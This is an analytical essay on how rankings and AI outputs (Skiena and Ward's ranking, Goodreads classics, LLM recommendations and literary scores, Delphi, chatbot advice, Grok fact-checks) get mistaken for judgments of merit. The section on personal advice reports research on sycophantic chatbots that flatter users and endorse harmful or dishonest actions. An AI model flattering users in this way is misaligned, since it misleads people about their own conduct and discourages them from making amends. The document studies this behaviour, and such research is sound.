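Many critics picked out ranks they found absurd. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2014), in *Who's Bigger*, objected that William Henry Harrison, who was US president for one month, ranked 288th. Davis thought it simply wrong to rank Queen Victoria 16th, since she had almost no political power, or to rank Ada Lovelace well above the mathematician Emmy Noether.

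The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general objection in The New Republic's *Statistically, Who's the Greatest Person in History?* If more Wikipedia pages link to Hitler than to Darwin, that shows little about which man was more significant. Measuring influence would require estimating how history would have gone without each person, which is difficult because history happens only once. Sunstein warned against measuring one thing and then suggesting that one has "also measured something else", which is very close to a definition of scope misattribution.

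Critics also complained that a ranking based on English-language articles favoured Americans. DeGroot counted 24 Americans in the top 100 and noted that the ten highest-ranked suffragists were all American. On their blog, Who's Bigger (2013), Skiena and Ward replied that studies of Wikipedia in other languages had found similar names at the top. Eom and Shepelyansky had combined link-based rankings from nine languages, and nine of their top ten people were also in Skiena and Ward's top 31. This is a fair defence of the biggest names, but the comparison also supports the critics, because none of Eom and Shepelyansky's top ten is American, while Skiena and Ward's includes three American presidents.

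The ranking's creators make their boldest defence of it by claiming that it is better than the experts. They compared it with 35 published rankings of presidents, authors, athletes and others. On average, the published lists had a correlation of 0.49 with one another and 0.554 with the algorithm's ranking, which the slides call evidence that the algorithm is "substantially superior to human rankings".

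That conclusion does not follow, because combining several imperfect measurements cancels out some of their errors. Suppose that every expert list reflects a shared view plus its own independent errors, and that any two lists have a correlation of 0.49. The average of k lists will then have a correlation with a further list of

0.49 × √k ÷ √(1 + 0.49 × (k − 1))

For two lists this is about 0.57, so averaging two experts would do as well as the algorithm. The published lists of presidents agreed closely (0.909), but the algorithm's correlation with them was only 0.655. Some of the 35 lists were measures of attention, including one based on Twitter followers and Facebook connections, so agreement with those lists is not evidence of historical judgment.

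Skiena told Pacific Standard that the algorithm had ranked George W. Bush too high, at 36th, and that he "objectively" belonged at around 200. Skiena is probably right, but his correction relies on a standard of significance that is not part of the algorithm.

### The Goodreads "classics"

Skiena and Ward inferred importance from links and page views, but readers on Goodreads label books as classics themselves. Goodreads, an Amazon-owned social network for readers, had over 120 million members when Walsh and Antoniak studied it. Members can file any book on "shelves" that they name, such as "classics" or "dark-themes". Counting these labels shows which books the most members have filed under "classics".

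Walsh and Antoniak took the 100 works that Goodreads members most often tagged as classics between 2006 and 2019. They added the 100 works tagged as classics that members read most in one week of September 2019, because the site's classics page displays a list of that week's most-read classics above the most-tagged ones. Because the two lists overlapped, the combined list had 144 titles.

They then compared the Goodreads authors with those on two lists from education. One came from Advanced Placement (AP) English, a programme of advanced courses in American high schools, and the other from the Open Syllabus Project, which collects college reading lists. More than a third of the Goodreads authors were on the AP list, and about half were among the 200 authors colleges assigned most.

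Almost 94% of the Goodreads authors were white, compared with 86% of the Open Syllabus authors and 70% of the AP authors. The Goodreads list had six Black writers, including Chinua Achebe and Toni Morrison, but no Asian, Asian American or Indigenous writers. Writers of popular fiction were better represented than on the syllabuses, with Frank Herbert's *Dune*, Stephen King's *The Shining* and several Agatha Christie mysteries on the list. Walsh and Antoniak acknowledge that American racial categories are a crude way to sort authors from many countries and periods.

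A free vote among readers produced a less diverse list than teachers did. Walsh and Antoniak suggest that readers go by the syllabuses they remember or imagine rather than current ones. One reviewer had long meant to read *1984* because it was a book "you are supposed to read in high school". The tag therefore often records a reputation that a book acquired elsewhere. A school that chose its set texts from the Goodreads list would partly be copying an older syllabus while believing it had independent evidence from readers.

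Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep these titles prominent. It sells advertisers access to people interested in "classics", publishes its own editions of out-of-copyright works, and produces audiobooks of famous novels narrated by film stars. Walsh and Antoniak describe schools, publishers, film studios and Amazon as parts of a "classics industry", in which each profits from the reputations the others maintain.

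Goodreads's design affects which opinions of a classic people see. The site shows at most 300 reviews of a book in any one sorting order, and its default order favours reviews with many likes and comments. Reviews near the top then attract more of both. Walsh and Antoniak collected nearly 128,000 reviews and found that those in the default order came from a smaller group of people and averaged 261 words, compared with 92 for the newest reviews and 55 for the oldest. A study described in infoDOCKET's *Who Decides What Is Read on Goodreads?* (2025) also found a rise in sponsored content, and measured for the first time how common incentivised reviews are.

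### What language models recommend

Someone who asks a chatbot for the ten essential works on a subject gets a plausible list, often with no explanation of how the works were chosen. Researchers have studied such lists most closely for scholarly papers, because citation counts indicate how well known each paper is.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references that ten models produced in four fields. Among the real references, the median number of citations ranged from 359 to 1,132, depending on the model, compared with a median between 50 and 100 for papers in those fields.

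This comparison exaggerates the difference between chatbots and human authors, who also cite famous papers far more than others. In a hypothetical field where 90 papers have 50 citations each and ten have 1,000 each, the median paper has 50 citations. But the ten famous papers received 10,000 of the 14,500 citations, or 69%, so the median entry in people's reference lists is a paper with 1,000 citations. Models may also get the details of famous papers right more often, in which case excluding false references would remove many of their attempts to cite obscure work.

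However, models do seem to favour famous work more than people do. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises large experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models amplified the existing human bias towards highly cited papers and prestigious journals. Although the findings on fame are consistent, those on age conflict. The models in these experiments preferred recent papers, whereas *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that ChatGPT preferred older ones.

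One likely cause is the text that models learn from. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) used OLMo, a model whose training text is public, and counted how often each person or thing appeared in that text. When models judged which of two things was more popular, their answers followed these counts more closely than they followed popularity on Wikipedia. The effect was strongest in larger models. The questions concerned popularity, not merit, but a model asked for the "best" novels could well draw on the same information.

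Models show a similar preference for popular options in multiple-choice tests. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that the preference did not weaken as one family of models grew 64-fold in size. It was weaker but still present in models that reason before answering. The study tested GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken.

The evidence on books is less direct. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Chang and colleagues that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better when tested on their knowledge of popular novels by white American authors than on novels by Black American authors or English-language novels from around the world. A model is unlikely to recommend a book it has little information about, but the researchers did not test recommendations.

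Models can push results towards popular items or away from them. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) used a model to fill gaps in data about which items people would like, then compared recommenders on the completed data. With films, the extra judgments made recommenders that favour popular items look less successful. With books, they had the opposite effect, because most of the missing judgments concerned popular books.

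There is strong evidence that models favour well-known papers, but concentration also depends on how often different users get the same ones. For example, two chatbots could both recommend only highly cited papers and still have no recommendations in common.

### What a model's literary score responds to

Users can also ask a chatbot to judge the quality of a text. Birger Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, gave 30 passages to the model DeepSeek R1. The passages came from six categories, ranging from acclaimed novels to anonymous forum posts, and the model put about 80% of them in the right category.

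Before giving a score, the model named the source of six passages in its written reasoning, all of them literature or prestigious journalism. The four literary passages it recognised averaged 9.5 out of 10. It did not name the fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, and gave it 8. To test whether fame had raised the scores, Moëll used imitations of the five novelists' styles with new characters and subjects. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. As Moëll acknowledges, the imitations were also worse writing, so the gap does not isolate the effect of fame.

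In a second experiment, Moëll weakened five famous passages one feature at a time. Toni Morrison's "124 was spiteful", for instance, became "124 was mean" in the version with simpler words. The table shows how many points the passages lost on average. The figures for a second model, QwQ, come from a single run.

| Change to the passage | Loss, DeepSeek R1 | Loss, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
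| Less imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Fragmented structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these | 5.64 | 3.80 |

The scores depended much more on structure and voice than on vocabulary, although the model's reasoning often included praise for precise word choice. Its explanations were therefore a poor guide to what affected its scores. The effects also varied by author. A generic voice lowered Virginia Woolf's score by 5.7 points but George Orwell's by only 0.4.

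Fame could still be part of the explanation. A passage with a few simpler words remains easy to recognise, while one with a new structure and voice may not, so some of the larger drops in score might have occurred because the model could no longer identify the author. But fame cannot explain everything, because the imitations had no famous source and still scored far higher than the most heavily altered originals, which fell to between 2 and 5. Moëll had no human ratings of the same passages, so it is unclear whether readers would have reacted the same way.

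A score can also come from reputation alone. Tianyu Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, had GPT-5-mini rate 100 short stories on a five-point scale for their treatment of culture, emotion and philosophical questions. Fifty were canonical, 30 came from old pulp magazines, and language models wrote the other 20. The average score was 3.74 when GPT-5-mini had only the story, and 3.72 when it had only the title and author and had to draw on what critics thought.

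Wang and Zhou treat this as a sign that the method is robust. But equal averages could hide large differences between individual scores, because gains for some stories cancel out losses for others. The result is also puzzling because the 20 machine-written stories presumably had no critics, yet the model still scored them. A user given such a score could not easily tell whether it reflected the text, its reputation or neither.

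Canonical stories also received only slightly higher ratings than pulp stories, averaging 4.02 versus 3.85. The machine-written stories, mostly from small open models, averaged 2.83.

### Whether people take the lists as judgments of worth

Skiena and Ward took their ranking as a guide to who belongs in textbooks. There is less evidence about ordinary users. One Goodreads member, Bren, first gave *Lolita* three stars "in deference of its classic status", then lowered the rating to two after seeing friends criticise other famous books. A book's standing can evidently affect what people say about it. But Bren was deferring to the novel's general reputation and to the "book snobs" who might defend it, not to a count of tags.

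Bren's review also shows that a reader can call a book a classic without thinking it good. A review by Peter Derk shows the same. He enjoys writing "really nasty" reviews of classics because, he says, one person's opinion will not affect their reputations. Such readers would not be misled by a list of most-tagged classics, since they would read it as a list of books with a certain status.

The best experimental evidence comes from a different kind of list, one of trending topics. Zhang and Ng found that students who saw the topics' ranks judged their importance more in line with those ranks. A similar experiment could show people the same novels with and without ranks and ask which ones schools should teach. Another version could tell some participants that a chatbot had chosen the novels. Until researchers run such experiments, the claim that people treat these lists as a canon is plausible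 but largely untested.

### Whether canons have changed

The most relevant long-run evidence also comes from Goodreads, which introduced a recommender in 2011. *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (2025) used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally members' activity was spread across books. Inequality was high and fairly stable, especially after 2012, and even higher among authors than among books. These results show no sign that the recommender made reading much more concentrated.

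This is weak evidence either way. The coefficient can stay the same while every book in the top 100 changes. There is also no similar site without a recommender for comparison. Without one, inequality might have fallen as more people joined, so a stable coefficient could hide an effect of the recommender.

Online ratings also cover a short period. *MajinBook* (2025), which describes an open catalogue of world literature, notes that Goodreads ratings span only about two decades and should be treated as a snapshot of current tastes. A feedback loop like the one in Music Lab could entrench an early lead within days, but a novel's place on syllabuses may take a generation to settle. Officials who used ChatGPT to choose library books for removal changed what some people could borrow, but this is a much smaller effect than changing a canon.

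Better evidence would come from comparing syllabuses, anthologies and prize shortlists from before and after teachers, editors and juries began to consult rankings or chatbots. Researchers would also have to show that these people relied on the rankings or chatbots when making their choices. So far the influence is easier to trace in the other direction, from schools to Goodreads.

### Works that older gatekeepers ignored

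A change in the canon would not necessarily be a loss, because the older gatekeepers left out a great deal. *Computing the Formal and Institutional Boundaries of Contemporary Genre and Literary Fiction* (2025) cites Verboord's finding that, in American, French and German literature from 1960 to 2009, women were better represented on bestseller lists, which measure only sales, than among winners of literary prizes, where juries were trying to judge merit.

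Kill Your Darlings' *How Goodreads Is Changing Book Culture* argues that online book culture is more open to marginalised groups than traditional publishing and criticism have been. *What Is A Reader?* (2020) similarly argues that Goodreads readers are changing the canon. The list that Walsh and Antoniak compiled supports this for genre fiction but not for race. Most of its genre fiction, including more books by Agatha Christie, came from counting what members had read that week. The books that members called classics were mostly ones already taught in school.

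Algorithms have a similarly mixed record. According to *Who Gets Cited?*, gender and country biases are weaker in models' reference lists than in human ones, and models sometimes slightly correct them. But Lassen and colleagues, cited in *Computing the Formal and Institutional Boundaries*, found that machine learning models favoured men when classifying novels as canonical or not.

Skiena and Ward suggested that women's low ranks in their list could show how much the historical record neglects them. This is a good use of the data, but it conflicts with their other claims, as Davis pointed out in SIAM News. If a woman ranks low because people have neglected her, her rank cannot also accurately measure how much she mattered.

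## Delphi's predictions of moral opinion, taken as moral verdicts

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, put a program called Delphi online. Visitors typed in a situation and got a reply such as "It's wrong" or "It's okay". Each reply was a prediction of what American crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) would say, but it read like a moral judgment.

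### What Delphi learned to predict

*Can machines learn morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, which holds about 1.7 million examples, each pairing a short text with a judgment. Most come from an earlier collection called Social Chemistry. Its creators gave crowd workers everyday situations from sources that included a newspaper advice column and r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The workers responded with rules of thumb, such as that it's rude to run a blender at 5am.

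The 1.7 million examples represent a smaller number of separate opinions. Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules about 104,000 situations. The Delphi team turned these into about 1.45 million examples by rephrasing actions as questions, adding background details, and reversing rules to teach the model to reject the reversed versions. For some of the other sources, the team worded the judgments using its own list of phrases.

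The team then trained a language model with 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to produce the judgment that went with each text. Training of this kind normally minimises a penalty, which Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, write as

−Σ log p(j | s)

Here, s is the text, j is the recorded judgment, and p(j | s) is the probability the model gives that judgment. The sum runs over all examples. The penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match how often people gave each answer. If 70 of every 100 workers would call an action wrong and 30 would call it okay, the ideal model gives those answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. But Delphi displayed only one answer, so a visitor could see "It's wrong" both for that action and for one that 99 of 100 workers would call wrong.

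Roughly speaking, Delphi predicted which short judgment an American crowd worker would most likely attach to the words it was given. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the workers were mainly white and educated.

Not all of their judgments were moral. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unhealthy but hardly unethical. The 2025 paper defends collecting a broad range of judgments by arguing that psychologists have found no coherent line between moral rules and social conventions. This is a reasonable defence of including judgments about rudeness, but not of including judgments about allergies, which concern neither moral rules nor conventions.

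### Accuracy in the lab and on the public's questions

The table compares Delphi with the best result that the team got from GPT-3, a general language model of the time.

| Test | Delphi | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| New Norm Bank examples, overall | 92.8% | 82.8% |
| Sorting actions into good, bad or a matter of choice | 80.4% | 50.0% |
| Sorting actions into bad or not bad | 93.5% | 68.9% |
| 259 situations that the researchers wrote | 88.7% | 75.4% |

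Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 66.1% on the third test. GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed, scored 79.5% on the Norm Bank without seeing any examples first.

These scores measure agreement with crowd workers. In their first paper, Jiang and colleagues wrote that Delphi predicted the "correct judgment" 92.8% of the time. In the 2025 version, they described the same figure more accurately, as how often Delphi's predictions matched the workers' labels.

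None of these tests used questions from the public, which were often stranger than the training examples. The team later selected 78,131 of the public's queries and paid annotators to check and correct Delphi's answers. It chose frequent queries and ones that mentioned race, gender or other identities, so the share of answers the annotators corrected would not be the error rate for everything people asked.

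The team retrained the model on the corrected answers and tested it on about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right. The original Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of the statements, most often those about poor or homeless people or people from regions in conflict. The retrained model's answers contradicted 0.68%.

The wording of these statements mattered more than the retraining. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the original model's disagreement fell to 0.19%. A visitor who saw only the reply that poor people do not have a right to own property could not tell whether it was a description of how poor people are treated or an endorsement of it.

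### What visitors made of it

Demand for Delphi was heavy from the start. Downes (2021) reported in *Ask Delphi*, a blog post dated 17 October, that the site had failed a few times because of overload. By the time Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in 2022, visitors had sent more than four million queries.

Many people shared the silliest replies on social media. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called it okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors also got racist and sexist replies fairly easily. The team reports that Delphi called genocide "okay" if it created jobs, and called practising the drums acceptable at 12:15pm but rude at 12:30pm.

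Delphi's worst replies mispredicted what crowd workers would say. Hardly any crowd workers would approve of a genocide that created jobs, so a visitor who accepted Delphi's approval of one would be over-relying on a bad prediction. Scope misattribution is easier to isolate when the prediction is right. If most workers would call it rude to skip a cousin's wedding, a visitor who concludes that skipping it is wrong has treated a fact about opinion as a moral verdict.

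There is little direct evidence of how many visitors reasoned this way. Someone who types in an outrageous case to amuse friends is not consulting an authority. Commentators did describe the replies as moral opinions. Carnegie Council suggests poorer families may feel that "Delphi's opinions" favour the rich, and Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* calls the replies "moral pronouncements". But these phrases could be shorthand, and writers who found the replies ridiculous were not deferring to them. The public clearly saw Delphi as a machine that judged right and wrong, but it is much less clear that people accepted its judgments.

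As with "Who's Bigger?", some of the best evidence of the wider reading comes from the people who built the system. Their language encouraged that reading, since they named the program after the ancient Greek oracle and called its data a "moral textbook". *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), the first version of Talat and colleagues' critique, notes that three of the Delphi researchers had marked the replies they considered "approximately correct". One of these replies told pregnant women not to drink coffee. Checking whether a reply matches what crowd workers would say requires asking crowd workers, so the researchers seem to have been judging the advice itself, though they may have meant only a rough check.

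### Changes to the site

Within days of Delphi's launch, its site described the program as a model of "people's moral judgments on a variety of everyday situations" (quoted in Downes). This accurately described its scope, but it appeared alongside replies that did not mention people's judgments.

According to Carnegie Council, the institute added a disclaimer within days of the first embarrassing replies. Soon afterwards it made visitors tick three boxes accepting terms and conditions before asking anything. It also reworded the display to introduce each answer with "Delphi speculates". By 2022 it had removed a feature that ranked two actions by acceptability, and had put the retrained model online.

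Only the retraining has a measured effect, which is that Delphi's disagreement with human rights fell. Nobody appears to have tested whether the disclaimer, the boxes or the new wording changed how visitors interpreted replies, although researchers have tested disclaimers on other systems.

The disclaimer may have done little to prevent misreading. Talat and colleagues quote it as "Model outputs should not be used for advice for humans", which rules out one use of the answers but doesn't explain what question they answer. A visitor could easily take it to mean that Delphi was judging right and wrong and sometimes got it wrong. The word "speculates" has the same weakness, since people can speculate about ethics as well as about opinion. A reply such as "most of our American crowd workers would probably call this rude" would have been harder to misread.

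### Whether predicting moral opinion amounts to judging

Talat and colleagues argue that no disclaimer could make Delphi purely descriptive. In their view, a moral judgment is a claim about how people ought to act or how the world ought to be, and Delphi produces such a judgment for any situation a visitor enters. Its output is therefore prescriptive, even if its data only describe what people think.

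They also object that a model that reproduces the prevailing view treats it as morally correct, even though majorities can be wrong. Prejudice against Roma people is widespread in Europe, and in some places most people share it, so a model trained on opinions from those places could present the prejudice as common sense. Societies have corrected such views through argument, but nobody can argue with a model's output or hold the model responsible for it.

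Jiang and colleagues reply that reporting a moral opinion does not mean endorsing it. The World Values Survey has asked thousands of people for their moral views since 1981 and publishes the most common answers by country, but its researchers do not tell anyone to agree with those answers. Jiang and colleagues say Delphi's output can be read in the same way. Claiming that everyone should follow it would require a further argument, which they do not make.

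The reply is right about surveys, but Delphi did not present its results as a survey does. A survey reports who was asked and what percentage chose each answer, and Delphi's outputs included neither. Jiang and colleagues give "people think abandoning babies is bad" as an example of a descriptive claim and "abandoning babies is bad" as an example of a prescriptive one. Delphi's outputs had the prescriptive form. The team later raised the open question of whether a model could report a range of moral opinions, which would have made it more like a survey.

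However, this is a problem with how Delphi presented its predictions. Talat and colleagues go too far in suggesting that any model which predicts moral judgments must itself be prescriptive. The same model could have printed "about 70% of our respondents would call this wrong", which would be a claim about respondents, and its truth wouldn't depend on whether the action is wrong. Such a claim might still influence people. Jiang and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to say an action should be avoided if they believe most others avoid it. But opinion polls can have the same effect, and few people would call a poll a moral ruling.

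The critique applies better to what the team did next with Delphi. In one experiment, another model wrote five possible continuations for each sentence of a story, and Delphi scored them. The program subtracted the negative score from the positive one to get a "moral acceptability score", then generally kept the highest-scoring continuation. Human raters found the resulting stories more caring and fair than those from the ordinary methods. The team may well have improved the stories, but it was no longer just describing opinion, because it used predicted approval as a standard for deciding what another program wrote.

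### Whether averaging opinions could reveal moral truth

Jiang and colleagues take no position on whether moral truths exist, but they note that someone who believes in them could compare Delphi to averaging people's guesses of the number of marbles in a jar. The average is often closer to the truth than most individual guesses. Talat and colleagues had already rejected a similar comparison with guessing the weight of an ox, because anyone can check an ox's weight but, in their view, morality has no single answer of that kind.

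The comparison has a problem even if moral truths exist. If every guess contains an error that everyone shares (b) and an independent error of typical size s, the average of n guesses has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/n

If people guessing a number of marbles share an error of 10 and each has an independent error of 50, a single guess will typically be off by about 51. Averaging 2,500 guesses reduces this to about 10, and more guesses won't bring it below 10. Crowd workers from one country and mostly similar backgrounds are likely to share some moral errors, and collecting more data from the same people wouldn't remove them.

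The Delphi team based its method on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for common patterns in many people's moral judgments. Rawls later argued that ethics must "work from both ends", using principles of justice to correct widely shared opinions and vice versa. Delphi mainly follows the 1951 proposal, although the team chose some of its data to counter racism and sexism.

Talat and colleagues also argue that a diverse set of judgments is useless as a basis for a moral system because the judgments conflict. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral philosophers routinely begin with conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. They are right about philosophy, but they concede that Delphi does not resolve conflicts this way, and its answers about drumming follow no apparent principle.

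### Personal advice from chatbots

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT has no single target like the Norm Bank. People now ask chatbots about their own disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. The paper studies sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with or flatter users too much.

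They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and older versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 r/AmITheAsshole posts where the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong.

For the forum posts, the researchers told the models to output only a verdict, so the result may not reflect normal replies, which would discuss the dispute at length. In a further test, on 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, the models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that explicitly took a side. The typical model took a side in about 1,430 cases, so it explicitly endorsed the action in roughly a tenth of all its replies.

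Three experiments with 2,405 Americans measured how such advice affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table shows the effect of approving advice compared with disapproving advice.

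| | Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | Imagined dispute, reply labelled AI or human | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 points | +1.55 points | +1.03 points |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 points | −1.04 points | −0.49 points |

The live chat is the most realistic test, and its effects are the smallest. It also did not compare flattery with neutral advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the paper, that they instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Some of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Nobody else heard the other side of these real disputes, so some participants may have been correct to feel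 that they were in the right.

### Whether people called the flattering chatbot objective

Some participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" and "fair", or said that it gave guidance "free from bias". Cheng and colleagues found that people who had talked to the critical chatbot made such comments about as often, so flattery did not make the chatbot seem more objective. People seem to have had trouble recognising that either chatbot was biased, although the researchers had fixed both chatbots' verdicts in advance.

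This is better evidence of scope misattribution than anything known about Delphi's visitors, because participants described in their own words how they saw the advice. They thought they had an impartial opinion on their dispute, but the flattering chatbot had been instructed to approve of whatever they had done. Ordinary chatbots have no such instruction, but Cheng and colleagues argue that training on users' immediate satisfaction also pushes them toward approval.

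The second experiment directly measured how objective people thought the adviser was. Among those who considered it more objective, approving advice had a larger effect on their belief that they were right and on their reluctance to make amends. Cheng and colleagues did not assign people to see the adviser as objective, so the link could partly run the other way, with people rating the adviser as more objective because they found its advice convincing.

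The same experiment gives little evidence that people defer to machines in particular; they evidently respond to being told they are right, whether the reply seems to come from an AI or a person. Participants read identical replies, which the researchers attributed to one or the other. The label made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, and neither did a friendly tone.

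Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, describes an exchange about the study in the journal Science that July. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that strangers on a forum are a poor comparison, since people also flatter one another in ordinary life. Cheng and colleagues replied that judgments from paid crowd workers gave similar results, and that no single comparison is ideal because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an assistant and a neutral judge. This mixture of roles also makes replies easy to misread, because the support someone may want from a friend is misleading if they take it as a neutral judgment.

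### Moral advice on dilemmas

*Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) found that people's responses to an AI's moral verdicts depended partly on whether the AI agreed with them and partly on their general attitude to AI, so they did not accept the verdicts unconditionally. People would not treat a moral authority this way, since its verdict should count most when it contradicts their own.

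They can still think highly of the advice. Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o's advice with that of The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings show that people found the advice good, which it may have been, but not that anyone would have treated it as the final word.

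An older experiment tested whether a chatbot's advice changes moral judgments. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked an early version of ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers were for the sacrifice and others were against it. The researchers then gave 767 Americans one of two such dilemmas, along with one of ChatGPT's answers, which they attributed to ChatGPT or a human moral adviser.

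Participants tended to agree with whichever answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. The answers contained arguments, so some people may have found the reasoning persuasive. But 80% said the advice had not affected their judgment, and the views they believed they would have held without it still leaned towards the answer they had read. Surveys that ask people whether they rely on chatbots for moral guidance could therefore underestimate how many do. And because ChatGPT argued for both sides, two people who asked it the same question could have received opposite answers and each become more confident in the one they read.

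## Grok's replies on X, taken as fact-checks

Since March 2025, people on X have been able to get a reply from Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, by tagging its account in a public thread. According to the newsletter Indicator, "is this true?" was the most common message they sent it in the first six months. Grok usually answers within minutes. A language model writes the reply from the thread and any search results, though it may read like the result of a check.

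### How Grok composes a reply

The question "is this true?" doesn't specify a claim, so Grok has to work out which one to check from the post above, including any pictures. If the post pairs a genuine photograph with a false caption, "true" and "false" could both be defensible answers. Grok can also draw on news reports, other posts on X and any Community Note, a correction written by volunteers that X displays when raters with different rating histories find it helpful.

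Grok roughly computes what a helpful assistant would reply, given the material it has. Developers also train chatbots to be accurate, so when reliable outlets have covered a claim, a plausible reply will usually be correct. But Grok can sound just as sure about claims those outlets haven't covered.

Fact-checkers gather evidence that may not be online yet. After a missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, some posts claimed that footage of the damage came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. The Persian-language fact-checking organisation Factnameh traced key footage to the school. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), by ASL19, the group behind Factnameh, counts 560 mentions of Factnameh in Grok's replies by 8 April. In such replies, Grok was passing on a check that people had already done.

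Chatbots are much better at reporting a fact-checker's verdict than at checking claims themselves. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models, not including Grok, on more than 6,000 claims rated by the American organisation PolitiFact. The best setup scored 0.27 out of 1 without help and 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. The higher score mostly reflects the model's ability to find the verdict in a summary.

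Fact-checkers also choose which claims to take on, partly by whether a claim can be checked at all, whereas Grok takes whatever people send. Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 for *Fact-check?*. Among the questioned posts for which they had an answer, Grok declined to judge only 2.1% and gave a mixed verdict on 20%.

### Who asks, and how often the bots agree

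In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests made between February and September 2025 to Grok or a similar bot from the AI search company Perplexity. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and most concerned politics, economics or current events.

People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier research using professional fact-checkers and crowds found the same difference in accuracy. But users chose which posts to question, so the bots' ratings do not cover everything either party's supporters post.

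When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false, so at least one was wrong, provided they were checking the same claim. Even if they made no other mistakes, their average error rate on posts they both rated would be 6.8%. The real rate is probably higher, because both bots can make the same mistake.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers. They have since revised the paper, and Wack and Warren report the new figures.

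| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests counted | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts rated by fact-checkers | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |

Perplexity's agreement in the February version was 57.7%. Grok's gap with the professional fact-checkers shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4, but more than half of that change came from the fact-checkers agreeing with one another less often. The September figure is for Grok-3. In the February version, Grok did better through xAI's API than in its public replies on X, so the two columns may not describe quite the same system.

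On these posts, Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker about as often as two professionals agreed with each other. Two fact-checkers differed on about four posts in ten, so a single fact-checker's rating also seems less final.

### How far people rely on the replies

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examines a random sample of 169,137 posts invoking Grok between March and May 2025. In the sample, 76.8% of users invoked it only once, and the median reply had 44 views and no likes. The paper concludes that adoption was "widespread but shallow". Requests to verify something made up 17.8% of the posts, a higher share than Renault and colleagues found, probably because the two teams defined and counted such requests differently.

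The single-use figure probably understates how often people came back, because a sample of posts misses much of each person's activity. The two bots had about 22 million interactions over the whole period Renault and colleagues studied, based on their figures (1,671,841 ÷ 0.076), so the sample is probably a small fraction of the total. If it caught 5% of posts, someone who had tagged Grok ten times would have a 40% chance of appearing in it at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 32% chance of appearing exactly once (10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹). About 79% of the ten-time users in the sample would therefore look like one-time users.

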